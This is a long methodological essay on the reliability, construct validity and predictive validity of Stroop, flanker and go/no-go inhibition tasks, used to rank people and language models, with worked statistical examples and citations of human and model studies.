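ICC = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance between sessions + error variance)

The variance between individuals reflects lasting differences in people's scores. The variance between sessions reflects changes that everyone shares, such as improvement with practice. The error variance reflects changes that differ from person to person. An ICC of 1 means that each person would get the same score again, and an ICC near 0 means that the scores hardly predict who will do well next time. By common conventions, .6 is good and .8 is excellent.

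Hedge and colleagues tested two samples of students, one of 50 and one of 62, in two sessions three weeks apart. After exclusions, between 45 and 57 students per sample remained for each task.

| Measure | ICC, sample 1 | ICC, sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop interference (response time) | .60 | .66 |
| Flanker interference (response time) | .40 | .57 |
| Stop-signal reaction time (integration method) | .36 | .49 |
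| Go/no-go false alarms | .76 | .76 |

These estimates are rough. The 95 percent interval for the flanker value of .40, for example, runs from .12 to .61. Still, the false-alarm rate was the most reliable of the four measures in both samples, and it is the only one that involves no subtraction.

Krajcsi (2026) argues in *Reliability and statistical power* that the paradox comes from using "reliability" to mean two things. Absolute reliability is the size of the measurement error, while relative reliability, which the ICC measures, compares that error with the differences between people. An error of 30 milliseconds is large if people differ by 5 milliseconds and small if they differ by 200. To show that an effect exists, researchers want both the error and the differences between people to be small, but to rank people, they want large differences. A robust effect can therefore have any level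 of relative reliability.

This explanation resolves the contradiction but not the practical problem. It also means that an ICC describes a test in a particular group. As Krajcsi notes, the same test can be less reliable among university students than in the general population, because students are more alike. Likewise, a reliability figure from a mixed set of language models doesn't carry over to the few models a buyer is choosing between.

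### Why subtraction can make a ranking worse

In Hedge and colleagues' first sample, flanker response times had an ICC of .74 on congruent trials and .66 on incongruent ones, but the difference between them had an ICC of only .40. People who respond quickly on congruent trials also tend to respond quickly on incongruent ones. Subtraction removes this general speed, as intended, and with it much of the variation between people. The measurement errors don't cancel in the same way, because they are largely independent across the two conditions.

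true variance of the difference = Var(I) + Var(C) − 2 × Cov(I, C)

error variance of the difference = error variance of I + error variance of C

Here I and C are the scores on incongruent and congruent trials, and Cov is their covariance, which is high when people's true scores rise and fall together. Suppose true response times have a standard deviation (SD) of 50 milliseconds in each condition, the errors have an SD of 30, and the true times correlate at .8. Each condition then has a reliability of 2,500 / 3,400, or .74. For the difference, the true variance drops to 1,000 and the error variance rises to 1,800, so the reliability is only .36.

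The difference in flanker error rates was an exception, with ICCs of .58 and .72, higher than those for the difference in response times. Hedge and colleagues explain that people rarely made errors on congruent trials, so there was little variation to subtract, and the difference mostly reflected errors on incongruent trials.

If every language model in a comparison is capable enough to be nearly perfect on congruent trials, interference is almost the same as the error rate on incongruent trials, and subtracting the congruent error rate barely reduces reliability. Weak models vary much more on congruent trials, so subtraction removes more of the differences between them.

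However, dropping the baseline is not a general solution. Hedge and colleagues point out that uncorrected response times correlate with intelligence, so a score without subtraction can be reliable because it measures something broader than inhibition. In a model test, incongruent accuracy alone would also reward a model for recognizing colors or formatting its answers correctly.

### What changes when a model takes the test again

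In a model test, the individual is one model in a stated version and setting. A session is a complete repeat of the test, and error is anything in the repeat that changes one model's score relative to the others'. Zhang and colleagues simulated 120 participants with GPT-4o, so they measured one individual 120 times, and the differences among the simulated participants are error. Lin warns against treating such dependent responses as independent observations and advises researchers to define the unit of analysis before they start.

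For people, a repeat usually means another day. For models, a tester has to choose what to vary:

| What changes | Example in a Stroop test | How to reduce the error |
|---|---|---|
| The sampled answer | "Blue" on one run and "red" on the next at temperature 1 | Average several runs |
| The computation | The same prompt on different hardware | Use higher numerical precision, or average reruns |
| The items | Other pairs of words and colors | Use more distinct items |
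| The prompt | Another wording, layout or order of options | Average over several prompts |
| The model | An unannounced update by the provider | Record versions and dates, and test all models close together |

Only some of the variation between test settings is error. To decide which, Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, suggest asking whether people name the setting when they report the result. If nobody would report the exact wording of the instruction, wordings are interchangeable and the tester can average over them. If people do name the setting, as in "accuracy with two worked examples", it defines a separate measurement. By this rule, models need separate rankings for Stroop scores with reasoning on and with reasoning off.

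Averaging over specific settings can hide a reversal in which model scores higher. Li and Ni tested models on 2,365 multiple-choice science questions, using four wordings and four orders of the answer options. Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no worked examples, but lost by 16.6 points when it contained two. Averaging the two settings put Qwen ahead by 6.4 points. Across four sets of questions, Li and Ni found 16 such reversals, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them.

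### Why temperature zero does not remove error

Even at temperature zero, repeating a prompt may not give identical answers, because computers round numbers during the calculation and the order of the additions affects the rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a provider's server usually processes several users' requests in one batch, and that a different batch can change the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on what other people are asking.

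Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. On a small set of competition math problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. The two models without a reasoning mode had standard deviations below 2 points. The variation almost disappeared with higher numerical precision.

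Long reasoning texts are more likely to differ between runs because one changed token can change the rest of the text. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run. In another run, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent. This is less likely to affect a one-word Stroop answer, which has fewer tokens. When Hou and colleagues reran their direct-answer models for an analysis of confidence, more than 95 percent of the responses matched the original run.

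Even if a model always gives the same answers, its score still depends on which items were chosen. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that never change their answers and get 50 and 52 right on 100 true-or-false questions. Another 100 questions of the same kind could easily reverse their order, because a score of around 50 has a standard deviation of about 5 questions. A rerun at temperature zero uses the same questions, so it misses this error and can make a test look far more reliable than it is.

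*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) includes a direct comparison, though for persuasion rather than inhibition. When one of its methods was repeated, the new ranking of ten models correlated with the original at .79 at temperature zero and at .68 in a plain repeat. Ten models are too few to distinguish these two values, but both are well below a perfect correlation.

### How many trials a ranking needs

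For accuracy scores, a tester can estimate the error before running anything. If a model's true accuracy is p, its accuracy on n independent trials has an error variance of p(1 − p) / n. Suppose a model is right on 95 percent of congruent trials and 90 percent of incongruent ones, with 100 trials of each:

error variance of interference = (.95 × .05) / 100 + (.90 × .10) / 100 = .001375

The square root is .037, or 3.7 percentage points. The model's true interference is 5 points, but its measured interference will be below 1 or above 9 about a third of the time.

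This error matters more when the true differences between models are small. If the models' true interference has an SD of 3 percentage points, the variance between models is .03², or .0009, and the reliability is .0009 / (.0009 + .001375), or about .40.

| True SD between models | Trials per condition | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 100 | .40 |
| 3 points | 1,000 | .87 |
| 30 points | 100 | .98 |

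A test with 100 trials per condition can therefore rank a mixed group of strong and weak models almost perfectly and still fail to rank the leading models. The last row assumes the same error variance as the first. Weaker models would have a larger error variance, but the reliability would be .97 even if incongruent accuracy were 50 percent.

If two models' true interference differs by 3 points, a test with 100 trials per condition would rank them in the wrong order about 28 percent of the time. With 1,000 trials per condition, this falls to about 4 percent.

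The same error weakens comparisons between groups, such as models from two companies. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* disputes some researchers' claim that low reliability matters only for ranking individuals. Suppose the two groups' average interference differs by 3 points and the true SD within each group is also 3 points, so the true difference is one SD. With a reliability of .40, measurement error widens the spread within each group, and the 3-point difference is only .63 of the observed SD.

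The calculation treats every trial as independent. If earlier answers stay in the conversation, one mistake can lead to others, and 100 trials contain less information than 100 separate conversations. But giving every model the same items reduces the error in comparing them, because an unusually hard item lowers all their scores. Sida Wang estimates that on a programming test with 164 problems, two models must differ by about 11 points for the result to be reliable if the comparison ignores which problems each one solved. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging several answers per problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

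A more serious omission is the effect of wording. Some models may do better with one prompt and others with another, and more trials with the same prompt can't average this out. Suppose these effects have an SD of 4 points, again with a true SD of 3 points between models. The formula becomes:

reliability = .0009 / (.0009 + .0016 / number of wordings + trial error)

With one wording and 1,000 trials per condition, reliability is .34 instead of .87, and even unlimited trials would raise it only to .36. Spreading the same 1,000 trials over ten wordings gives .75.

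*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports an extreme real case. It compared four models using scores from probes, which are tools that read information from a model's internal activations. With one prompt format and one sample of items, the reliability of the comparison was .018. The paper estimates that unlimited items would raise this only to .021, while unlimited prompt formats would raise it to .541. These values are uncertain because there were so few models, but they show why a ranking based on many trials can still be unreliable.

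### What CogBattery's high reliabilities mean

In CogBattery, models appear much easier to rank than people. Hou and colleagues report reliabilities of at least .972 for its 54 models on the five tasks that one group of human participants also completed, including Stroop, flanker and go/no-go.

However, these figures do not measure interference. For the Stroop task, Hou and colleagues averaged accuracy on congruent and incongruent trials instead of subtracting one from the other, and for the flanker task they averaged all three conditions. For go/no-go, they used d′. Citing Hedge and colleagues, they chose these performance scores partly because difference scores tend to be unreliable.

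Averaging scores across conditions keeps the general ability that subtracting them removes. A model that can't follow the format or identify the target does badly in every condition, so its low average is easy to reproduce. The models also varied greatly in size, which makes large differences between their averages likely. Stroop interference might also have ranked these models well, since it was much larger on average in the smaller models than in the nine largest.

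None of this shows that the test could rank the nine largest models, which all tied at zero false alarms on the go/no-go task. Repeating the task would probably give the same zeros, so the two sessions would match almost perfectly without showing which model is better at withholding a response.

High reliability can also distract from what a score measures. Rey-Mermet (2022) makes this objection to the human research in *The issue in attentional-control research is not the reliability, but the validity*. A "Stroop score" could be highly reliable but mainly reflect general competence.

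### More trials and better trials

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes K times as long:

new reliability = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

If reliability is .40 with 100 trials per condition, a tester needs about 610 trials per condition to reach .80 and about 1,375 to reach .90. In *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, Kadlec, Walsh and colleagues (2024) tested more than 250 people on 14 tasks, including a go/no-go task, and found that reliability rises faster on some tasks than on others. They offer an online tool that predicts how many trials are needed from a small pilot study.

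People need many trials because their response times vary so much from one trial to the next. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* estimates that this variation is about eight times as large as the variation between people. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (Kucina, Wells and colleagues, 2023) calculates from a similar ratio that a typical task needs 420 trials for a reliability of .8. But its formula uses the square root of the ICC, so its .8 corresponds to an ICC of .64. An ICC of .8 would take about 950 trials.

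Language models don't get tired, and a new conversation for each trial prevents practice effects, so running a long test is mainly a matter of cost. Finding enough different trials is harder. Six colors make only 30 incongruent pairs, and repeating a pair at temperature zero adds almost no information. A tester who wants 610 incongruent trials therefore needs about 20 versions of the prompt, which also helps average out the effects of wording.

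Redesigning trials can improve reliability more than adding trials. Kucina and colleagues redesigned the human tasks to increase conflict. In the flanker task, they placed the arrows close together and changed the target's position from trial to trial. On a third of the trials in some versions, people also had to respond to the feature they had just ignored, for example by reporting the word after naming its color. This discourages tricks such as blurring one's vision.

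In Hedge and colleagues' data, the standard flanker task needed 614 trials to reach what Kucina and colleagues call a reliability of .9 (an ICC of about .81). Their redesigned flanker task, presented as a video game, needed 72 trials. A version without the game needed 53, so the game was not the reason for the improvement. For the Stroop task, the number of trials fell from 520 to 199, and adding a conflict between the word's position and the correct key reduced it to 122.

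These figures come from trials within one session. Kucina and colleagues expect lower reliability between sessions, as in the three-week repeat by Hedge and colleagues. They also found that extra trials brought diminishing returns, mainly because people became more alike as they practiced.

A harder test for models could work the same way. Suppose a stronger prepotent response lowers average incongruent accuracy from 90 to 70 percent and widens the true SD between models from 3 to 10 points. With 100 trials per condition, the error variance nearly doubles, to .002575, but the reliability rises from .40 to .80. The redesign helps only if it widens the differences between models. If it lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount, the error variance grows and the ranking becomes less reliable.

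The added difficulty must also come from the conflict, and the tester can check this with neutral trials. If the tester uses a pilot study to select items that separate models well, some of those items will have looked good by luck, so the tester should measure reliability with new runs and preferably with new models.

Dang and Xiao (2026), in *Upfront design beats post hoc reliability fixes*, also favor improving tasks over correcting the scores afterward. An easier version of this idea is to score only the trials with the strongest conflict. *Quality Over Quantity* reports that this made human Stroop scores more reliable. For models, the tester could choose these trials by prior strength, but would have to choose them before seeing the interference scores.

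### Statistical models and probability margins

A simple interference score does not reflect whether it is based on 50 trials or 5,000. Rouder and Haaf (2019), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in experimental tasks*, propose hierarchical models instead. These estimate variation between trials and between people together, and pull extreme scores toward the group average when the evidence for them is weak.

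Snijder, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*, found good to excellent reliability with this approach in almost all of their tasks, where traditional measures had suggested poor reliability. But the hierarchical estimate describes how stable people's underlying differences would be without the noise from individual trials. A ranking based on the available trials still includes that noise, so it may be less reliable than the estimate suggests.

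Other results are less encouraging. In *Do modeling choices matter for the reliability of individual difference measures*, Donzallaz, Böhm and colleagues compared two ways of improving the statistical model and found that they increased reliability in only one of four datasets. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* concludes that the main advantage of hierarchical models is that they represent uncertainty realistically. That would be useful for a leaderboard, where several language models may have overlapping intervals, but hierarchical models can't replace missing data.

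Log-probability margins can separate models that tie on accuracy, but they still contain measurement error. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that token probabilities can shift between runs at temperature zero even when the output stays the same. A model may also have larger margins because it is more confident in general, so a ranking by margins could partly reflect general confidence.

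A margin can sometimes show which correct answers are fragile. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) compared eight copies of a small model that differed only in the random seed used in training. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores varied most between copies on questions with small margins (r = −.57). On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, margin size and score variation were almost unrelated (r = −.08). Margins may therefore improve one inhibition test but not another, so testers have to check their reliability, just as they do for accuracy.

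### Checking a ranking before publishing it

The simplest check is to divide the items and wordings randomly into two halves, calculate each model's interference in both, and correlate the two scores across models. Each congruent or neutral trial should stay in the same half as its incongruent counterpart. Because a single split can give a high correlation by chance, Snijder and colleagues recommend averaging over many random splits and using the Spearman–Brown formula to adjust for the shorter halves. They also distinguish an ICC that requires identical scores from one that requires only a consistent order. The second suits a ranking, because a new set of items that lowers every model's score by 5 points doesn't change their order.

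With only a few models, the reliability estimate is very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether a handful of models would keep their ranks on safety tests when the tests or the surrounding software changed. Its reliability estimate was .251, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to .879. A tester with five leading models may therefore be unable to tell whether their ranking is reliable.

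In that case, reporting each difference between two models with its interval is more informative. Li and Ni name a winner only if the interval excludes zero in the same direction in every named setting, and they adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons. They leave other models unranked. For the two models with 5 and 8 points of interference, 100 trials per condition would give a 95 percent interval for the difference of roughly −8 to 14 points, so the test could not show which one is better.

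## Construct validity: whether the tasks measure one ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, and a test can lack it even if it ranks models consistently. If the Stroop, flanker, go/no-go and stop-signal tasks all measured one ability to hold back prepotent responses, people who did well on one would tend to do well on the others. Psychologists have looked for this pattern for decades with mixed results, so basing a model task on a human one doesn't establish that it measures inhibition.

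### Correlations among the human tasks

The students in the study by Hedge and colleagues, about 100 across the two samples, took all four tasks. On every measure below, a higher score means weaker inhibition, so a single shared ability should make all the correlations positive.

| Pair of measures | Observed correlation | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| SSRT and go/no-go false alarms | .52 | .90 |
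| Stroop and flanker interference (response time) | .14 | .25 |
| SSRT and flanker interference (errors) | .14 | .26 |
| SSRT and flanker interference (response time) | −.14 | −.31 |
| Go/no-go false alarms and Stroop interference (response time) | −.14 | −.21 |
| SSRT and Stroop interference (response time) | −.06 | −.11 |

The only strong correlation was between the two tasks that require people not to press a key. Stroop and flanker interference were barely related to each other or to performance on those two tasks.

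Measurement error may explain some of the low values, because noise in either score weakens the correlation between them. A formula by the psychologist Charles Spearman estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

SSRT and false alarms have reliabilities of about .44 and .76, which give a divisor of .58 and raise their correlation from .52 to .90. For SSRT and Stroop interference, the divisor is about .53, but the correlation only moves from −.06 to −.11, because dividing a correlation near zero by .53 leaves it near zero.

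The figure of .90 is probably too high. Hedge and colleagues averaged each person's scores over two sessions before correlating them, but their corrected values match those obtained using the reliability of a single session, which is lower than that of an average. Estimating the reliability of the averages with the Spearman–Brown formula gives a corrected correlation of about .72, which is still a close relationship.

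The correction also widens the 95 percent confidence interval. With 100 people, the interval around a correlation of −.06 runs from about −.25 to .14 before correction and from about −.5 to .3 after it. A modest relationship between stopping and Stroop interference therefore remains possible.

The two flanker rows have opposite signs. People with a long SSRT tended to lose more accuracy but less time to the neighboring arrows. Hedge and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a speed-accuracy trade-off, since cautious people make fewer errors but take longer. Someone who looked at only one flanker measure could conclude that good stoppers are either good or bad at the flanker task, depending on the measure.

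### The dispute over a common ability

Correlations between single tasks can understate a shared ability, because each score also reflects skills that only that task requires, such as naming colors. Factor analysis avoids this problem by estimating what several tasks have in common, called a factor.

Friedman and Miyake (2004), in *The Relations Among Inhibition and Interference Control Functions*, applied factor analysis to data from 220 adults. One factor represented the ability to withhold prepotent responses, measured by tasks including the Stroop and stop-signal tasks. Another represented the ability to ignore distractors, measured by tasks including a flanker task. These two factors were closely related, but neither was related to a third, the ability to resist interference from material learned earlier.

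Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer (2018), in *Should We Stop Thinking About Inhibition?*, gave 11 tasks to younger and older adults. The measures were reliable but correlated only weakly with one another. The researchers also found one factor for prepotent responses and one for distractors, but these explained little of the variation in scores. Older adults did worse than younger ones on the prepotent-response factor and better on the distractor factor, which is hard to reconcile with a single ability that declines with age. The researchers concluded that the results cast doubt on whether tests can measure inhibition.

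Because the individual measures were reliable, noise is a poor explanation for the weak correlations. Friedman and Miyake could still be right, since a factor can exist even if each task reflects it only slightly. But then a score from a single Stroop test is a weak predictor of how well a person holds back responses elsewhere, and a language model test based only on that task has the same weakness.

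### Whether the Stroop effect reflects control

Algom and Chajut doubt that even the Stroop task alone measures control. They argue against conflict monitoring theory, which holds that people detect the conflict on an incongruent trial and respond by focusing harder on the ink color. The theory rests mainly on two findings. Interference is smaller when 80 percent of trials are incongruent than when 20 percent are. People also respond faster to an incongruent trial when it follows another one.

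Algom and Chajut think that properties of the stimuli explain both findings more simply. When most trials are congruent, for instance, the word is a good guide to the ink color, and people may learn to rely on it. They also list results that the theory has trouble with:

- Slight changes in how much the word or the color stands out can make interference large, zero or reversed, although the words stay readable and the number of incongruent trials stays the same.
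- Congruent words speed up color naming compared with neutral words, and sometimes this help accounts for most of the Stroop effect.
- Stroop's own color-naming sheets contained only incongruent words, which should have kept people on their guard throughout, yet the interference was among the largest ever recorded.

These objections weaken the idea of trial-by-trial adjustment more than they weaken the behavioral definition of inhibition. A person who says "blue" when shown RED printed in blue has still given the required answer instead of the one that reading would produce. But the first result is a problem for test scores. If small changes in print determine the size of the interference, two people or two models may differ because one processes the word more strongly, not because the other resists it better. CLIP is an example, because the word dominated its processing of the image before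 any instruction could play a role.

Vision-language models also respond to the previous trial. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, 12 of 13 models gave the second word's ink color a higher probability if the first word was incongruent. The two words never shared a color, so the models were not repeating one. The paper acknowledges another possible explanation, that the first conflict may clarify the task. The answer "red" to RED in red fits both reading and color naming, but the answer "blue" to RED in blue shows that the task is to name the ink color. This explanation relies on the input, like those that Algom and Chajut prefer for people.

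### What the scores of 54 models have in common

CogBattery provides the broadest evidence on how such tasks relate to one another in language models. Hou and colleagues gave each of 54 models one score on each of 13 tasks and ran a principal component analysis. The first component, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, accounted for 39 percent of the variance and correlated .80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Models that did well on one task thus tended to do well on many, and these were mostly the larger models.

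A correlation between two inhibition tasks is therefore weak evidence that they share anything specific. Suppose Stroop and go/no-go scores each correlate .80 with log size and have nothing else in common. They will then correlate .80 × .80 = .64 with each other. A partial correlation removes the part that size explains:

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

Here x and y are the two tasks and z is log size. If the tasks correlate .70, the partial correlation is (.70 − .64) / .36, or about .17.

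Luo and colleagues suggest that vision-language models use a general control mechanism across the Stroop and flanker tasks. In the short version of their study, they report that the models fell into three groups on the standard tasks, with some guessing, some misled by the conflict and some nearly perfect. General ability could produce the same grouping in every task, and the short version doesn't report the correlations between tasks that would test this.

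Hou and colleagues tested whether related tasks share something beyond general ability. They sorted the 13 tasks into five groups based on their origins in psychology. Stroop, flanker and go/no-go formed the cognitive control group, and the other groups covered working memory, memory for past material, social reasoning and judging one's own knowledge. They left out one model family at a time and predicted its score on each task from its general performance on the other 12, then added its average score on the other tasks in the same group as a predictor. If the three control tasks share an ability, a family's flanker and go/no-go scores should help predict its Stroop score.

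The added information reduced the prediction error by 3 percent, with a 95 percent interval from −5.9 to 6.0. Hou and colleagues also tried all 600,600 ways of sorting the tasks into groups of the same sizes as the psychological ones, and 14.6 percent of them did at least as well. The psychological groups therefore had no reliable advantage over random ones.

Hou and colleagues ran a simulation to check whether their null result could have come from an insensitive test. In a sample of 345 people who took five of the tasks, correlations between tasks in the same group were about .16 higher than correlations between tasks in different groups. When the researchers built this difference into simulated model scores, the true grouping ranked among the best 5 percent of groupings in 97 of 100 runs, so the comparison with random groups would almost certainly have detected grouping as strong as the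 human estimate. The interval for prediction error was much less sensitive and excluded zero in only 26 runs.

The human estimate is uncertain. In the models, tasks in the same group correlated no more strongly with each other than with tasks in other groups. But the interval for the difference between people and models includes zero, so the data don't show that the tasks are organized differently in models than in people.

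The test also evaluated all five groups together, so it can't show whether the three control tasks belong in one group. If the other groups were arbitrary, averaging across all five could hide a real link among the control tasks. The Stroop and flanker scores were also averaged over conditions, and such averages mostly reflect general competence.

Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis with 12 more specific measures, including the extra errors under conflict in the Stroop and flanker tasks and the false alarms in the go/no-go task. The groups again brought no reliable gain. But these measures have a different flaw that could hide a real relationship. Many models were guessing on the flanker task, so low interference there often meant failure, while low Stroop interference usually meant success.

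A fairer test would include only models that pass a neutral-trial gate on every task, then correlate their interference scores, adjusting for model size. It would need a larger pool of capable models, because few of the 54 models passed even the lenient flanker gate.

### Memory and control in six models

Psychologists also judge a test by how it relates to other abilities. In people, working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, correlates with the ability to ignore distractors. De Langis and colleagues found no such link in six models. All six could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people typically manage about seven. The models also beat people on tasks that combine remembering with checking sentences or sums, but did worse on the flanker task and on the card-sorting task, in which the rule changes.

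These models clearly show strong memory and weak control when they answer directly, but the absence of a correlation is much less certain. With only six models, a correlation must exceed about .81 to be statistically significant, so the study would probably have missed one as strong as those usually found in people. Some of the memory tasks also couldn't rank the models because every model scored nearly perfectly.

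The card-sorting errors show that a low score on a control task need not mean weak inhibition. After the rule changes, following the old rule is the prepotent response. Healthy adults in the comparison study followed the old rule on 12 percent of trials and made other errors on 9 percent. With the basic instructions, the six models followed the old rule on only 2 to 9 percent of trials and made other errors on 60 to 81 percent. They had mostly failed to learn any rule, so they usually had no habit to overcome when the rule changed.

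### From errors to architecture

Patel and colleagues go further and conclude from their long Stroop lists that the design of current language models lacks something that people have. Nearly all of these models are transformers, in which "attention" is a calculation that determines how much each token draws on the information in other tokens. Patel told Dolan that human attention consists of three overlapping systems: alerting, orienting and executive control. They write, in a passage quoted by TechRadar, that recent improvements to transformers have focused on memory and not on these "core limitations of attention mechanisms".

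The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On long lists, the models can still read the words but no longer name the ink.
2. The instruction has therefore lost out to the habit of reading.
3. In people, executive control keeps an instruction in force against a habit.
4. A transformer has no component designed for this.
5. The failure therefore comes from the architecture.

The second step is open to doubt because a model that loses its place in the list can also give wrong colors. The last step is weaker still, because if the architecture made control impossible, no transformer should be able to resolve the conflict. Interference was much smaller in the larger transformers that Hou and colleagues tested, and in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, two Qwen2.5-VL models with 32 and 72 billion parameters named the ink colors correctly in every condition.

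Wang and colleagues infer that control may not require a special top-down module, which is almost the opposite of what Patel and colleagues conclude. They note that computer simulations of the Stroop task, starting with an influential one from 1990, contain hand-built units that strengthen color naming when the instruction calls for it. Vision-language models have no such units, but the larger ones learn to resolve simple conflicts through ordinary training.

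Defenders of the architectural claim can reasonably answer that one or two words are not a list of 40. Wang and colleagues also found that large models fell below chance when a task contained two conflicts at once. When a photograph carried a written label, 35 of the 47 models were clearly better at reading the label than at naming the object, and this preference appeared in both large and small models. Wang and colleagues expect that removing it will take changes to the architecture or the training, not just larger models.

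Training may also produce a control component that nobody designed. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* identified a candidate in a model with 4 billion parameters, a group of internal features that were more active on an incongruent word when the previous word was also incongruent than when it was congruent. Setting these features to zero raised the Stroop error rate on incongruent words from 17.5 to 59.2 percent after a congruent word, and from 2.5 to 20.8 percent after an incongruent one. Performance on congruent words hardly changed.

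This pattern would be expected if the features help the model hold back the printed word. But a model can get congruent words right by reading them, so damage to its color naming would produce the same pattern. Testing neutral words would distinguish the two explanations. The altered model also sometimes wrote "ink" instead of a color, which suggests that the damage went beyond inhibition.

Training could explain the original failure as well. Neuroscience News attributes it to language models being trained above all to read and predict text, so that reading takes over as the list grows. If this is right, different training could fix the problem without a new architecture. Patel responds that practice on the task would teach only a narrow skill. Researchers could test this by training a transformer on conflicts that look nothing like the Stroop task, then giving it long Stroop lists. If it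 did well, the architecture would not be the obstacle. Training a different architecture on the same data would show whether transformers are unusually prone to this failure.

GPT-5's perfect score with code counts against the broad claim that transformers can't pursue a goal despite a habit, since the model chose a method that would satisfy the instruction for the whole list. The score doesn't bear on the narrower claim about direct answers.

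Patel and colleagues showed that the models they tested often failed to name ink colors in long lists when they answered directly, but we can't tell why from their error rates. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (2025) argues that reaction times and error rates are also poorly suited to identifying the mechanism in people, because interference can arise at several points between starting a task and responding.

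Two models can have the same accuracy and the same margin on a task even though one overcame a much stronger habit. Suppose that, when given a rule, both models favor the correct answer over the prepotent one by 2 nats. Without the rule, the first model favors the prepotent answer by 8 nats and the second by 1. The rule has then shifted the first model by 10 nats and the second by 3. Testers can detect this difference by measuring prior strength, but they still won't know how the network produced the shift.

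### Whether scores predict behavior outside the task

Someone who deploys a model wants to know whether, in ordinary work, it will follow an instruction that goes against its habits, and probably doesn't care about ink colors. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts whether the model will follow such instructions.

The human evidence is mixed here too. In Friedman and Miyake's study, people with weaker inhibition also reported more everyday mental lapses. *Working memory supports rapid talker and accent accommodation* (2026) measured attention with a Stroop test and the Trail Making Test. The two scores were uncorrelated, and neither was significantly related to how much listeners struggled when the speaker changed. According to the paper, other attention tests might have predicted this difficulty better.

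In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared language models' scores on human questionnaires with the models' behavior. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, then had them write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighborhoods to Black and white users, and give advice on moral dilemmas.

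Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another as theory predicts. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a rank correlation of .47). But the scores did not predict the models' behavior. The correlations were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote letters that praised women for their warmth, a stereotype that can hurt a job candidate. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or race trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not.

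This explanation doesn't apply directly to inhibition tasks, because a model answering a questionnaire reports which opinions it agrees with, while a model doing a Stroop trial has to withhold a word. The study is still relevant because its tests correlated with each other as expected but failed to predict behavior. Even if Stroop, flanker and go/no-go scores were closely correlated in models, researchers would have to check separately whether they predict anything useful.

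Wang and colleagues come close to such a check by testing the same 47 models on classic Stroop and flanker tasks and on more realistic ones. In one realistic task, a picture shows a giraffe in the ocean, and the model has to name the animal's natural habitat. Accuracy fell under conflict in both kinds of task. However, the main text compares average scores and doesn't report whether the models with the most interference in the classic tasks also had the most in the realistic ones. That correlation, adjusted for model size, would be more informative than the averages.

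A direct test could use ordinary requests that oppose a model's habits, such as copying a text without fixing its typos or summarizing a report without bullet points. Running the same requests without the restriction would confirm that the model has each habit. A second set of instructions should be equally demanding but oppose no habit, such as using a particular file name. If Stroop interference measures inhibition, it should predict failures on the habit-opposing requests even after adjusting for model size and for failures on the second set. If it predicts failures on both sets equally well, it is probably measuring general instruction-following.

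Such a study needs reliable scores and many models. Spearman's formula, used in reverse, gives the correlation to expect from noisy measures. If the true correlation between Stroop interference and rule-breaking is .60, but the two measures have reliabilities of .40 and .80, the expected correlation is .60 × √(.40 × .80), or about .34. With 30 models, a correlation has to exceed about .36 to be statistically significant, so the study would more likely than not miss the relationship.
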